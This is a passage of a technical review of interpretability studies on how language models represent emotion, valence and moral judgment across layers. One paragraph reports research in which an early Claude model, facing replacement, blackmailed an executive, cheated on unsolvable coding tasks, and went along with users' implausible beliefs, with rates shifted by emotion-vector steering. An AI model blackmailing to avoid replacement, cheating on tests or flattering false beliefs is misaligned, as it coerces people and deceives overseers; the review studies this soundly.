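Copying is a less plausible explanation for the Tylenol example, because neither "1" nor "8" is an unpleasant token. The message is also cheerful, since the user feels great and wants more of the painkiller. To represent the larger dose as frightening, the model has to combine the number with the drug. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports a related test in which the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose. A useful control would use the same numbers in a harmless setting, such as a walk of 1,000 or 8,000 steps.

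When a word referred to a person, the model also retrieved that person's emotion rather than a general mood. The team wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions. When a later word such as "her" referred to the calm person, the "calm" vector rose in the later layers while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

The results for negation depend on which token is measured. At the emotion word, early layers respond similarly to "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion, and later layers separate the two. At "now", the end of the user's statement, even the early layers separate them, but at the colon that introduces Claude's reply, only later layers do. It would therefore be misleading to name a single depth at which the model "understands negation".

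Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers represent the emotional connotations of individual words, regardless of context. Later layers combine these connotations with the surrounding text and represent the emotion relevant to the tokens the model is about to produce. The researchers call the early-middle representations "sensory" and the middle-late ones "action" representations. This resembles the order of perception, value and action in the brain, though they describe the later stages as preparing output rather than a separate stage of valuation.

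Eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from Claude's, such as one from a user who is nervous about AI systems, provide evidence that emotion readings can reflect preparation for the reply. Readings during the reply correlated at 0.87 with readings at the colon just before it, but at only 0.59 with readings at the end of the user's message. A high reading of "terrified" at the colon may therefore partly reflect the worried reply that follows. Preparation is a weaker explanation for the difference between the Tylenol doses, which already appears within the user's message.

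### The search for a lasting emotional state

Claude's emotion vectors represent the emotion that matters for the current or upcoming text. When Claude writes a story, for instance, they temporarily track the character's emotions, as Anthropic explains. Human emotions are less local, and people who receive terrible news usually stay sad while they read something cheerful.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more persistent signal by training a classifier on dialogues in which a speaker has one of 15 emotions. In some dialogues the speaker expresses the emotion, and in others hides it or talks about something unrelated. On new dialogues of these kinds, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 39 to 83 percent, compared with 6.7 percent expected by chance.

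The classifier's apparent success didn't carry over to a large collection of ordinary documents. The passages with the highest scores contained little recognisable emotion, and even those scores were low. The classifier had probably learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form that a linear classifier can't read, or the model might retrieve a character's emotion through attention only when that emotion is relevant. Either way, the result means that a concept can affect later text without being readable at every token in between.

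### Preferences and behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the emotion vectors affect Claude's choices. Claude chose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which included explaining science in simple terms and helping someone defraud elderly people. The team converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Activities that made the "blissful" vector more active tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that made the "hostile" vector more active tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

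The team then added emotion vectors at the tokens describing half of the activities, in the same middle layers where it had measured these activations. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' Elo ratings by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points means that an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen about 77 percent of the time. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector correlated at 0.85 with how well its natural activation had predicted preferences.

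The correlations with preference were about the same across layers, but adding the vectors strongly affected choices only in the middle layers. The team suggests that attention heads there may read the valence of each option. If so, a vector added after those heads would come too late to change the choice, though a probe could still decode it.

These interventions were very large, at half the typical length of the activations. When the team added the "blissful" vector at this strength and asked Claude to describe defrauding elderly people, Claude no longer mentioned fraud and described making someone's day brighter. Part of the change in preference may therefore come from a distorted description of the activity. At a lower strength, Claude still recognised the fraud but called it delightful, which fits a change in evaluation better.

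Much smaller interventions changed other behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learns it will be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model used blackmail 22 percent of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72 percent, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. On coding tasks that the model could not solve legitimately, moving the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1 raised its cheating rate from about 5 to 70 percent. The "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors made the model more likely to go along with users' implausible beliefs.

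Valence, the axis from good to bad, doesn't explain these effects alone, since both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail. The specific emotion also matters, although valence accounts for much of the pattern in the preference experiment.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that a consistent fear vector looks more like a learned semantic representation than an emotional process. This objection matters for whether Claude has functional emotions, but much less for where evaluative concepts form, because a semantic representation of fear already represents something bad. The paper also argues that Claude's emotion representations don't change its motivational state. The steering results are evidence against this, unless the effects of artificially strengthened vectors are a poor guide to what those vectors normally do.

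### Middle layers or late layers

Both studies find that a network represents the connotations of single words in early layers and the effects of context in later ones, but they differ on how much later. In OLMo-2 1B, contextual moral judgments are easiest to read around the middle layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, context still has a strong influence in the late layers, and Anthropic treats a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model as a good place to read the emotion that will shape the next tokens.

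Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Reblitz-Richardson measured how accurately a newly trained probe could separate two groups of sentences, while Sofroniew and colleagues mostly measured how active an emotion vector was. Suppose the average difference between two groups is 2 at a middle layer and 4 at a late layer, while the scatter within each group is 1 at the middle layer and 4 at the late one. The difference is larger at the late layer, but a probe would separate the groups more accurately at the middle one. But activations growing with depth can't explain Anthropic's whole pattern, because the difference between "good" and "hard" was largest in the early layers at the words themselves.

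The texts also differ in how much chance context has to affect the measurements. In Reblitz-Richardson's sentences, the contrasting word often comes near the end, and the analysis averages over every token, including those before it. The prompts given to Claude continue after the contrast, sometimes for a full sentence, and then Claude has to reply. The later tokens must get the earlier information through attention, and the last ones may already reflect the reply. The first study also concerns right and wrong in a small base model, while the second concerns emotions in a large model trained to converse.

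On the contextual test, the results from OLMo-2 1B favour a middle band over a late hierarchy. Claude's results are harder to place because Anthropic reports depths only roughly and tested most of the layer effects on a handful of prompts. A follow-up experiment could combine the two designs by adding the same neutral sentence, such as "Then she went home", after both members of each of Reblitz-Richardson's pairs and measuring the difference between them at each token. If the difference peaked in the middle layers at "humiliate" but in later layers at "home", the two studies may have measured the same evaluation at different points in the text.

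## Whether one direction serves different judgments, formats and languages

A network can take context into account and still represent each kind of evaluation separately. The direction that distinguishes a kind lie from a cruel one might be useless for telling a fair wage from an unfair one. To measure how general a direction is, researchers derive it from one task and use it in another without refitting. They can check whether its scores predict the answers in the new task, or whether adding it to the activations changes those answers. The more the tasks differ, the more abstract a direction has to be to work in both.

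### The Valence-Assent Axis

Lu and colleagues found their axis of judgment with principal component analysis, which needs no labels. One takes the activations h at a layer, subtracts their average and looks for the direction along which they vary most:

u = the vector of length 1 that maximises the variance of u·h

This direction, u, is the first principal component of the model's activations. If the activations differ mainly according to whether the model supports or opposes a statement, u will separate the two groups. A large imbalance between support and opposition could distort u, so the team derived it from 134 value statements that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct supported about as often as it opposed.

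The axes from support-or-oppose answers and 0-to-9 ratings agreed best at layer 28 of 48. The first component at that layer accounted for 26.3 percent of the variance, and a statement's position on it correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision. No other component had a correlation as high as 0.3.

For its experiments on eight models, the team chose one layer per model, at 42 to 74 percent of the depth and averaging 59 percent. The chosen layer was above 55 percent in all five Qwen models and below it in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. The team picked each layer from a band over which the two formats agreed well, so these figures indicate a zone rather than a sharp peak.

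The team then added the axis at layer 28 while the Qwen model did other tasks. The model judged news headlines more positively, whether it answered with the letters M and N or with a number. It also favoured the positive word when choosing between pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but the axis had no significant effect on its choice between "apple" and "banana".

The value axis also carried over to simple facts. Lu and colleagues had the model judge statements such as "'a' comes before 'b' in alphabetical order" and derived a separate axis from these judgments. The statements' scores on this axis correlated at 0.995 with their scores on the value axis. The same comparison gave 0.988 for sums and 0.964 for the valence of single words. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model represents "what is good" and "what is true" along one dimension, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis, and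 compare it to the single scale of common-currency theory.

Steering along the axis also changed the model's reasoning. When the team pushed the model to accept that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and reached the false conclusion consistently.

### Similar scores on different axes

The correlations above 0.96 are between the scores that the same items receive on two axes. The axes themselves are less similar. When Lu and colleagues compared them number by number, the value axis correlated at only 0.640 with the letter-order axis and 0.556 with the word-valence axis.

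A small example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose the activations for the letter statements have a standard deviation of 10 in one dimension, x, and 1 in another, y. The axis from the letter task is then (1, 0). If the value axis is (0.64, 0.77), the cosine between the two axes is 0.64. A statement scores x on the letter axis and 0.64x + 0.77y on the value axis. Because x varies ten times as much as y, these scores correlate at 0.99.

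Across the eight models, the value axis correlated at 0.33 to 0.68 with the word-valence axis and at 0.38 to 0.80 with the letter-order axis. Two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions would have a correlation close to zero, so the overlap is substantial. But a large part of each axis is also specific to its task.

### Good, true or just "yes"

In all these judgment tasks, the favourable answer is also the affirmative one. "A" means support, 9 means complete support, "M" means positive, and "right" confirms the claim about the alphabet. The axis might therefore represent agreement, or readiness to give the affirmative answer, rather than goodness. The letter task fits this simpler interpretation better, because there is nothing good about "a" coming before "b".

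In seven of the eight models, scores in the letter task also predicted the model's own answers better than they predicted the truth. For Gemma-2 9B, the AUROC was 1.000 for its answers and 0.706 for the truth. Agreement may not be the whole explanation, because the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, showed the opposite pattern (0.938 for its answers and 0.999 for the truth), and because the choice between "correct" and "incorrect" involves no statement to agree with. However, people also use "correct" to agree.

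Deciding between these readings would require varying both the question and the meaning of the answers. The table shows what three kinds of axis should do when a model that approves of returning a lost wallet answers three questions about returning it.

| Question | Answer | Axis of goodness | Axis of agreement | Axis of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it right? | Yes | High | High | High |
| Is it wrong? | No | High | Low | Low |
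| Is it right? Answer "No" if it is. | No | High | High | Low |

The prompts in the study by Lu and colleagues correspond to the first row. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the full control for a different judgment, whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. Their four main models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and included Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. At several depths, they computed the difference of means between correct and incorrect answers under the ordinary question, then applied this direction unchanged to the other two versions. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct from incorrect answers.

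| Relative depth | "Is it correct?" | "No" means correct | "Is it incorrect?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| 0.50 | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.783 |
| 0.75 | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.756 |
| 0.90 | 0.813 | 0.648 | 0.632 |
| 1.00 | 0.815 | 0.640 | 0.650 |

Up to the middle of the network, the direction works equally well for all three versions. In later layers, the required answer interferes with it. For Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, the AUROC at the final layer fell to 0.174 when the question was "Is it incorrect?". This means the direction usually ranked wrong answers above right ones, as a direction representing agreement or "yes" would. The judgment was still there, since the AUROC rose to 0.829 when Jang and colleagues removed a few directions, typically eight, along which the activations change with the instructions.

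The stable signal in the middle layers seems to reflect more than how hard a question is. Difficulty could have explained the original results, because the models were judging their own answers and rewording a question doesn't change its difficulty. But when the team instead used equal numbers of right and wrong answers from the datasets, the direction still reached 0.85 to 0.89, which difficulty alone wouldn't explain.

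Layer 28 of Qwen2.5-14B is at a relative depth of 0.58, soon after the depth up to which the direction for correctness was unaffected. This makes it less likely that the Valence-Assent Axis merely represents "yes", but doesn't rule it out, because Jang and colleagues used correctness labels to find their direction, whereas principal component analysis picks up whatever varies most, including the answer the model is about to give. Running the value statements and the letter task with all three kinds of question would settle whether the axis represents more than "yes".

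Such a control is better worded as "Is it wrong?" than as "Is it not right?", because what models mean by "yes" after a negative question can depend on the phrasing. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found that in English, "yes" matched the positive form of the verb, as in "Yes, I agree", in an average of 22 percent of replies to questions such as "Do you not agree?", but in 99 percent of replies to "Don't you think?". The judgments that models stated in full sentences hardly changed, correlating at 0.94 with those they gave in response to plain questions.

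Negation causes a different problem in the early layers. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the main direction in those layers ranks true statements above false ones when they are affirmative, but below false ones when they contain a negation. At layer 7, this direction accounts for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, while a direction that works for both kinds of statement accounts for about 10 percent. By the middle layers, the more general direction is the main one. A direction for truth or correctness thus seems to be most general around the middle layers, after the model has processed the negation and before it prepares its answer.

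### Moral verdicts and other verdicts

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* tests whether models represent moral wrongs such as theft along the same direction as faults such as rudeness and recklessness. In 14 models, Liga and colleagues computed one direction from the difference between morally better and worse acts, and another from the same difference in matters of prudence, manners, taste and evidence. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94. Adding the non-moral direction at three-quarters of the depth led every model to judge all kinds of phrase more favourably, including descriptions of things such as a harvest.

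In this experiment, the models completed phrases with words such as "acceptable" or "wrong" rather than having to say "yes". But the team added the direction at the last token before the verdict, so the direction could partly represent a positive next word.

Some information specific to morality remained. In eight of the smaller models, the team used a Jacobian lens to estimate how likely an activation made words such as "morality" and "ethics". At the best layer, 60 to 90 percent of the way through the network, these estimates distinguished moral norms from other norms with an AUROC of at least 0.95, even though the prompt named no standard. In seven of the eight models, removing the corresponding direction weakened moral preferences by only 2 to 11 percent and affected other preferences less.

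Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked for a direction that tracks the verdict on an act regardless of how the question frames it. Some questions mentioned a social rule and others the effects on those involved, but all asked whether the act was acceptable. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one direction tracked the framing and another tracked the verdict, most clearly at 34 to 47 percent of the model's depth. Scores along the two directions were almost uncorrelated, with an absolute correlation of at most 0.03 after rounding.

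This near-zero correlation is weak evidence that the model represents framing and verdict separately. Shi balanced the data so that each framing had equal numbers of permissible and forbidden acts. A score that tracks framing and a score that tracks verdict would then be nearly uncorrelated either way. Adding the framing direction also shifted the model's verdicts, so framing and verdict are not causally independent. On newly written questions, the framing probe was only 59 percent accurate, while a simple keyword search was 75 percent accurate.

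### Six moral foundations

A model can distinguish the concerns behind verdicts even if the verdicts share a direction. Yu and colleagues, for example, found separable directions for moral foundations. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much such directions have in common by computing the cosine similarity between the weights of each pair of the six foundation probes in OLMo-2 1B.

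At layer 7, the average was 0.26. Six probes built the same way for non-moral properties (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) averaged 0.013.

The choice of neutral sentences can produce a similarity by itself. Suppose that a researcher compares every concept with the same neutral sentences. Each direction is then m(i) − n, where m(i) is the average activation for concept i and n is the neutral average. If all these vectors have length 1 and are unrelated, the cosine similarity for two different concepts is

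(m(i) − n)·(m(j) − n) / (‖m(i) − n‖ ‖m(j) − n‖) = 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

because both directions contain −n. When Reblitz-Richardson used one set of neutral sentences for six non-moral concepts, the average was indeed 0.53. In the main comparison, every sentence had its own matched neutral sentence, which avoids the problem.

The common part of the moral directions may still be emotional rather than moral. The non-moral properties included sentiment, but a single emotional probe can't show whether several emotional subjects would share a direction. Testing this would require probes for unpleasant subjects with no moral side, such as storms, toothache and spoiled food. Reblitz-Richardson proposes a control of this kind but has not run it.

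The study also reports that the six directions span five effective dimensions at every layer, where the number of effective dimensions is how many principal components it takes to explain 90 percent of the variance. This is the highest possible value. Principal component analysis subtracts the average direction first, so the six centred directions d(1) to d(6) add up to zero:

d(6) = −[d(1) + d(2) + d(3) + d(4) + d(5)]

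The sixth direction is fixed by the other five, so it can't add a dimension. Six random directions treated the same way would also span five dimensions, so the result only shows that the foundations don't collapse into fewer. The average cosine between directions, c, is more informative. Without centring, a common axis accounts for roughly (1 + 5c)/6 of the six directions, which is 38 percent for c = 0.26 and 17 percent for unrelated directions.

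Moral foundations theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The directions show no sign of this split, but the test could not have detected it at the usual significance threshold. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value would be 0.10 even if the predicted division fitted best. The actual p-values were 0.40 or higher. The most common pairing, at 10 of 16 layers, was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups.

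Changing the sentences is a harder test of whether a foundation's direction generalizes. Reblitz-Richardson derived new directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 published vignettes. The old and new directions for the same foundation had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21. By the same method, directions for different foundations within the original dataset had an average similarity of 0.41, although shared neutral sentences inflate that figure. The new directions are noisy because each comes from five vignettes, but the old ones probably also depend on the style and subjects of their sentences.

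### Directions for dilemmas

If foundations were reusable building blocks, a dilemma between care and authority should combine their two directions. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more of agony. For each pair of foundations, a probe learned to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences. If d is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then

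membership = ‖projection of d onto the plane of its two foundations‖²

is the share of d that these foundations explain. The average was 0.118 at the best layer for each pair, compared with 0.044 for planes spanned by foundations that the dilemma doesn't involve. The overlap is real but small, and the two foundations contributed about equally to it.

Reblitz-Richardson takes the equal contributions as a sign that the model represents the conflict rather than a resolved judgment. But the probes were trained to separate dilemmas from neutral sentences, not right choices from wrong ones, so the model could encode a resolved judgment along another direction without affecting them. The other 88 percent of each direction may have little to do with conflict. The dilemmas read more like stories than the single-foundation sentences do, and the study attributes much of the difference between the two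 sets of directions to style.

### English and Chinese

English and Chinese words share almost no tokens, so a probe that works in both languages can't be relying on particular words. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, had a language model write about 15,000 moral sentences in the two languages. In one example, the narrator either volunteers at an animal shelter, which shows compassion, or ignores the animals' needs, which shows apathy. The sentences fall into ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each of five moral foundations.

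In Llama-3.1, probes trained and tested in English identified the category best at layer 17 of 32, with 65.6 percent accuracy (chance is 10 percent). Chinese probes peaked at about 63 percent around layers 15 to 17. Accuracy declined slightly after layer 20 in both languages. These results show where the categories are most readable within each language, but not where transfer between the languages works best.

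To measure transfer, Hu and colleagues trained a probe for each category in one language and tested it in the other, then computed

δ = accuracy from English to Chinese − accuracy from Chinese to English

Transfer was uneven:

| Category | δ | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Care | About −0.28 | Better from Chinese to English |
| Loyalty, vice | About −0.29 | Better from Chinese to English |
| Authority, virtue | About 0.22 | Better from English to Chinese |
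| Sanctity, virtue | About 0.30 | Better from English to Chinese |
| Sanctity, vice | Near 0 | Good in both directions |
| Fairness, vice; loyalty, virtue; authority, vice | Near 0 | Poor in both directions |

The team offers cultural explanations for the differences, suggesting, for instance, that Chinese probes for care work on English examples because the Confucian idea of *ren*, or benevolence, is broader than the English concept. Differences between the datasets could be a simpler explanation. The Chinese set had 11,014 sentences and the English set only 4,208, and they were not translations of each other. The labels also differ, since the Chinese word list puts incorruptibility under loyalty, while an English reader would expect it under fairness.

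Accuracy can also understate how much two languages share. If all Chinese sentences scored two points lower than English ones on a direction for care, an English probe with a fixed cut-off would miss many caring acts in Chinese but still rank them above uncaring ones. Similarly, some of the foundation probes in OLMo-2 classified stories poorly, but their directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 90 percent of pairs. Scoring translated sentences by AUROC would measure more fairly what English and Chinese share.

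Earlier attempts to find a moral direction across languages had little success. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) compared older models in five languages and found differences that did not correlate with human opinions. A shared representation also wouldn't guarantee the same verdict in every language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) studied 13 more recent models in six languages and found that moral judgments diverged considerably, while the reasoning behind them was more alike.

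### A shared part with specific remainders

These results fit best with directions that have one part in common and another part specific to each judgment. The apparent size of the common part depends on what is being contrasted. Directions that separate better from worse acts are very similar for moral and non-moral norms, with cosines of 0.72 or more. Directions that separate moral from neutral sentences overlap much less from one moral foundation to another, at about 0.26, because they also represent what the sentences are about. A model can therefore represent both theft and rudeness as bad while representing them as different kinds of offence.

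Common-currency theory would also require distances along the shared part to match the model's trade-offs, so that a difference of two units counts twice as much as a difference of one. The experiments with the Valence-Assent Axis show that one direction can raise or lower many judgments, but they don't test whether distances match trade-offs. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) derives its direction from a model's choices between pairs of options, which are more suitable data for such a test.

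A low cosine between two directions may come from noise or from differences in wording, so what remains after removing their shared direction needs a separate test. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable method for sentiment. It averages the change from negative to positive across tones and audiences, removes this shared direction, and checks whether what is left still varies systematically with tone and audience. The same procedure could distinguish a specialised moral scale from noise if applied to verdicts on theft, manners and essays.

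Agreement between answer formats peaks in the middle layers, which favours a middle band over a late hierarchy. The average similarity between the directions for the moral foundations shows no such peak. It stays between 0.22 and 0.27 at all 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, as one would expect if what the directions share came largely from the words and stayed in the residual stream.

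## Patching and steering layer by layer

A concept that a probe can read may have no effect on the output, because the probe reads the activations through its own weights and the later layers read them through theirs. Suppose R is the matrix through which some later step reads the stream. Leaving normalisation aside, adding a multiple of a direction v changes that step's input by

R(h + αv) − Rh = αRv

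which is zero if Rv = 0. If every later step ignored v in this way, a probe could still read it at all the remaining layers. The emotion directions in Qwen2.5 come close to this. They predicted sentiment well, but the model classified tweets almost as accurately after Khan and colleagues had removed them.

Patching and steering test whether later layers respond to changes in an earlier layer's activations. Patching traces information the model computed itself, while steering adds a direction the researcher chose. Neither shows directly where the model first computed an evaluation.

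### A patching sweep

Suppose a score measures how much more likely a model is to continue with positive words than with flat or negative ones. The clean prompt, "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", scores 4. The corrupted prompt has "news from" in place of "accepted into" and scores 0. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the vector at every layer and position. During the corrupted run, the saved vector for "accepted" replaces the one for "news" on entry to layer 8, and the remaining layers run as usual. If the score is now 3, then

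share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 75%

Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map. Part of it might look like this, with invented numbers for a 16-layer model:

| Position copied | Layer 2 | Layer 8 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "accepted" | 95% | 75% | 10% |
| Last token | 0% | 30% | 90% |

At layer 2, the vector at "accepted" holds little more than the word itself, so the 95 percent result mainly shows that the word matters. By layer 14, the later tokens have already received information from "news", so changing that vector comes too late. The last token has the opposite profile because attention brings information about the outcome there gradually. In the same model, patching only "accepted" would therefore give an early peak, and patching only the last token would give a late one. The map shows when the information moved,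 but neither peak marks the layer at which the model computed that the news was good.

### Bad news early, good news late

Venkatesh ran a patching sweep on three small instruction-tuned models with 16, 28 and 36 layers. Each of 100 neutral prompts, such as "I just received an email about my PhD program today", served as the corrupted version of two clean prompts, one where the writer "got accepted" into the programme and one where the writer "got rejected". Other prompts concerned careers and personal life, including biopsy results.

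For each prompt, Venkatesh recorded the layer where patching had the largest effect. This layer was typically 14 to 27 percent of the way through the model for bad news and 53 to 66 percent for good news. Venkatesh concludes that bad and good news involve separate processes rather than two ends of one axis.

A second test checked whether the models were reacting only to the topic. A prompt "flips" if its good version scores higher than its neutral version and its bad version scores lower. The table shows the share of prompts that flipped, the share whose good version raised the score, and the share whose bad version lowered it. The fourth column is the product of the good-version and bad-version shares. The last column, calculated from the study's test statistics, is the probability that a randomly chosen good-news prompt peaks at a later layer than a randomly chosen bad-news prompt, with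 ties counted as half.

| Model | Good news correct | Bad news correct | Product | Flip rate | Good news peaks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 88% | 70% | 69% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92% | 86% | 79% | 80% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 95% | 85% | 85% | 75% |

Venkatesh compares the flip rates with a chance level of 50 percent, but a model that reacted only to the topic would move both scores in the same direction and never flip. The models therefore clearly respond to more than the topic. However, the flip rates almost equal the products of the accuracies on the two versions, as expected if success on one version were independent of success on the other, so the flip test adds little to the separate accuracies. The test also measures only the output, so it can't support the claim about depth, and a model that merely recognised the words "accepted" and "rejected" would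 pass it.

The last column summarizes the main result better. Good news usually peaks later, but the order is reversed in about a fifth to a quarter of random pairings. The difference was also less certain for career prompts, where it missed the usual significance threshold in Qwen2.5-3B (p = 0.069).

### What could move the peak

In the method section, Venkatesh describes replacing the residual stream at a layer but doesn't specify which positions. If Venkatesh patched every position, the patched run should reproduce the clean score at any layer, and rounding errors or differences in padding would determine which layer ranked highest. The appendix contains maps by layer and position for a few prompts, so Venkatesh patched single positions at least there. The strongest signals in these maps tend to lie around the phrase that gives the outcome.

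Patching single positions causes its own problem because the prompts don't match word for word. "Accepted" and "rejected" are the fourth words of their sentences, while the fourth word of the neutral sentence is "an". Copying the vector for "rejected" at the input to the first layer therefore has the same effect as giving the model the sentence "I just received rejected email about my PhD program today". This is ungrammatical but still sounds like bad news, whereas "I just received accepted email" is less obviously good news. That difference could explain some of the early advantage for bad news. Neutral prompts that replace "accepted into" with "news from" would avoid this problem.

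Venkatesh defines the top layer as the one with the maximum patch effect, without saying whether this means the largest signed value or the largest absolute value. The two usually agree for good news, but they can pick out layers that are far apart for bad news, because copying bad news should lower the score. Suppose the effects of a "rejected" prompt are +0.2 at layer 2, −2 at layer 10 and −5 at layer 20. The largest absolute effect is at layer 20, but the largest signed effect is at layer 2, where the score barely changed. Using the signed maximum could therefore wrongly place bad news in the early layers.

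One reported result suggests that Venkatesh used absolute values. Across bad-news prompts, a larger maximum effect went with a more negative score (rank correlations of −0.49 to −0.68), as expected if the maximum measures size. By the same reasoning, good-news prompts should show an equally strong positive correlation, but theirs was only 0.11 to 0.37. Venkatesh takes this as a sign that good news is spread over many layers. Publishing the signed curves would resolve the ambiguity.

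The score also measures good and bad news differently. Its positive words include "congratulations", "thrilled" and "wonderful". Its negative words are "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry", and only "sorry" expresses something bad. If all six count, a rise of 6 in the log probability of "sorry" raises the negative average by only 1. Bad news may therefore lower the score largely by making congratulations less likely. An early peak for bad news would then mark the layer where the model becomes less likely to produce congratulations, which is simpler than representing a rejection.

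Venkatesh tried two other word lists. The average scores kept their signs, and the rankings of the prompts agreed moderately to strongly (0.47 to 0.87), but the size of the effect changed a great deal. For bad news in Qwen2.5-3B, the average drop grew from 9.2 to 20.2 with a list that included "unfortunately" and "sadly". Venkatesh compared the lists only on output scores, so we don't know whether the peak layers would stay the same with a different list.

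The steering results also give reason for doubt. Adding the good-news direction at the good-news layer made the score more positive for 92 to 100 percent of neutral prompts. The bad-news direction had weak effects in the Qwen models and the opposite of the expected effect in the Llama model. Venkatesh extracted both directions from the last token, but a fifth of the way through the network, attention has had little opportunity to move information about the outcome to that token. The bad-news direction may therefore contain very little of that information.

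Venkatesh suggests that the peak comes early because words such as "rejected" and "failed" are easy to recognise without context. Some of the existing prompts could test this. In "My biopsy results came back positive and I need further treatment", the word "positive" is bad news, and "My contract was not renewed" contains no strongly negative word. If bad news peaks early only because of its vocabulary, these prompts should peak later than those containing "rejected".

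### The search for a replication

No one seems to have repeated the sweep. The closest comparison is Hollowell's *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), which covers six models from Google's Gemma 2 family. Hollowell computed vectors for 171 emotions from stories, as Sofroniew and colleagues had done for Claude. At each layer, Hollowell passed every vector through the final normalisation and the output matrix to see how highly the emotion's own word ranked among 256,000 tokens, and counted the word as readable if it ranked in the top 10,000.

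In all six models, positive words became readable no later than negative ones, which would not be expected if negative valence generally formed first. But the four models with 2 and 9 billion parameters could show little difference in order, because the typical emotion word was readable from the first layer. In the two models with 27 billion parameters, the typical word started near chance and became readable at layer 23 of 46.

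This is weak evidence against Venkatesh's order, because the method only measures whether a vector points toward a word in the output vocabulary. A model could use a representation of bad news at layer 5 that doesn't point toward any such word until layer 23. Hollowell also found that vectors built from the embeddings alone correlate with human valence ratings at about 0.5, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 for vectors taken two-thirds of the way through the models.

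### The best layer for reading and the best for steering

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe works best. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this practice on three models that accept text, audio and images. They collected 375 samples expressing anger, calm, fear, joy or sadness, and trained a linear probe at every layer. For the main model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the reading curve shows how well probes trained on audio or images identify the emotion in text. It therefore measures how well the emotion signal generalizes across input types, as well as whether a probe can decode it.

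For steering, the team computed a direction for each emotion at each layer, removed the two main directions of variation in the data, and added the result while the model answered neutral prompts:

h ← h + α‖h‖v

Here v has length 1, so α = 0.12 means a push of 12 percent of the activation's current length at any layer. A separate classifier then estimated how much more joyful, angry or sad the answers had become. The sweep of Qwen2.5-Omni took 16,800 generated answers. These are the best layers in each model, numbered from zero, with relative depths in brackets:

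| Model | Layers | Best for reading | Best for steering | Correlation between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The team had decided in advance to count reading and steering as separate if their curves correlated below 0.30 or peaked at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second criterion, which is easy to meet by chance. Two peaks picked at random would be at least five layers apart about 70 percent of the time in a 28-layer model, and more often in a deeper one.

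Wang and colleagues call the steering band from 0.48 to 0.74 of model depth an architectural invariant. Three models are too few to support that claim, because three randomly chosen depths would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six. The MiniCPM peak at layer 19 is also doubtful. Steering that model toward joy at four layers at once had no detectable effect, so the peak may be the top of a nearly flat curve.

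The Qwen model provides the best evidence. Steering had almost no effect in the first six layers or the last three, and the effect peaked at layer 17 for anger, 18 for joy and 20 for sadness. Most of this evidence is for joy. When GPT-5.5 judged answers from a larger set of 150 prompts, with steering at four layers, the estimated probability of joy rose by 0.25, compared with only about 0.02 for sadness and anger.

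The paper's headline figure, a 26-fold gap, exaggerates the difference between layers. It compares steering at four layers together, which raised joy by 0.549, with steering at layer 27 alone, which raised it by 0.021. Steering at layer 18 alone raised joy by 0.152, about seven times the increase at layer 27. Even this ratio is unstable, since the true effect at layer 27 could easily be zero. It's safer to conclude that the direction worked at layer 18 and had no detectable effect at layer 27.

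### Why the middle may be best

A push at one layer can affect the output in two ways. The direction stays in the stream and changes the word scores directly, and the later layers may respond to it:

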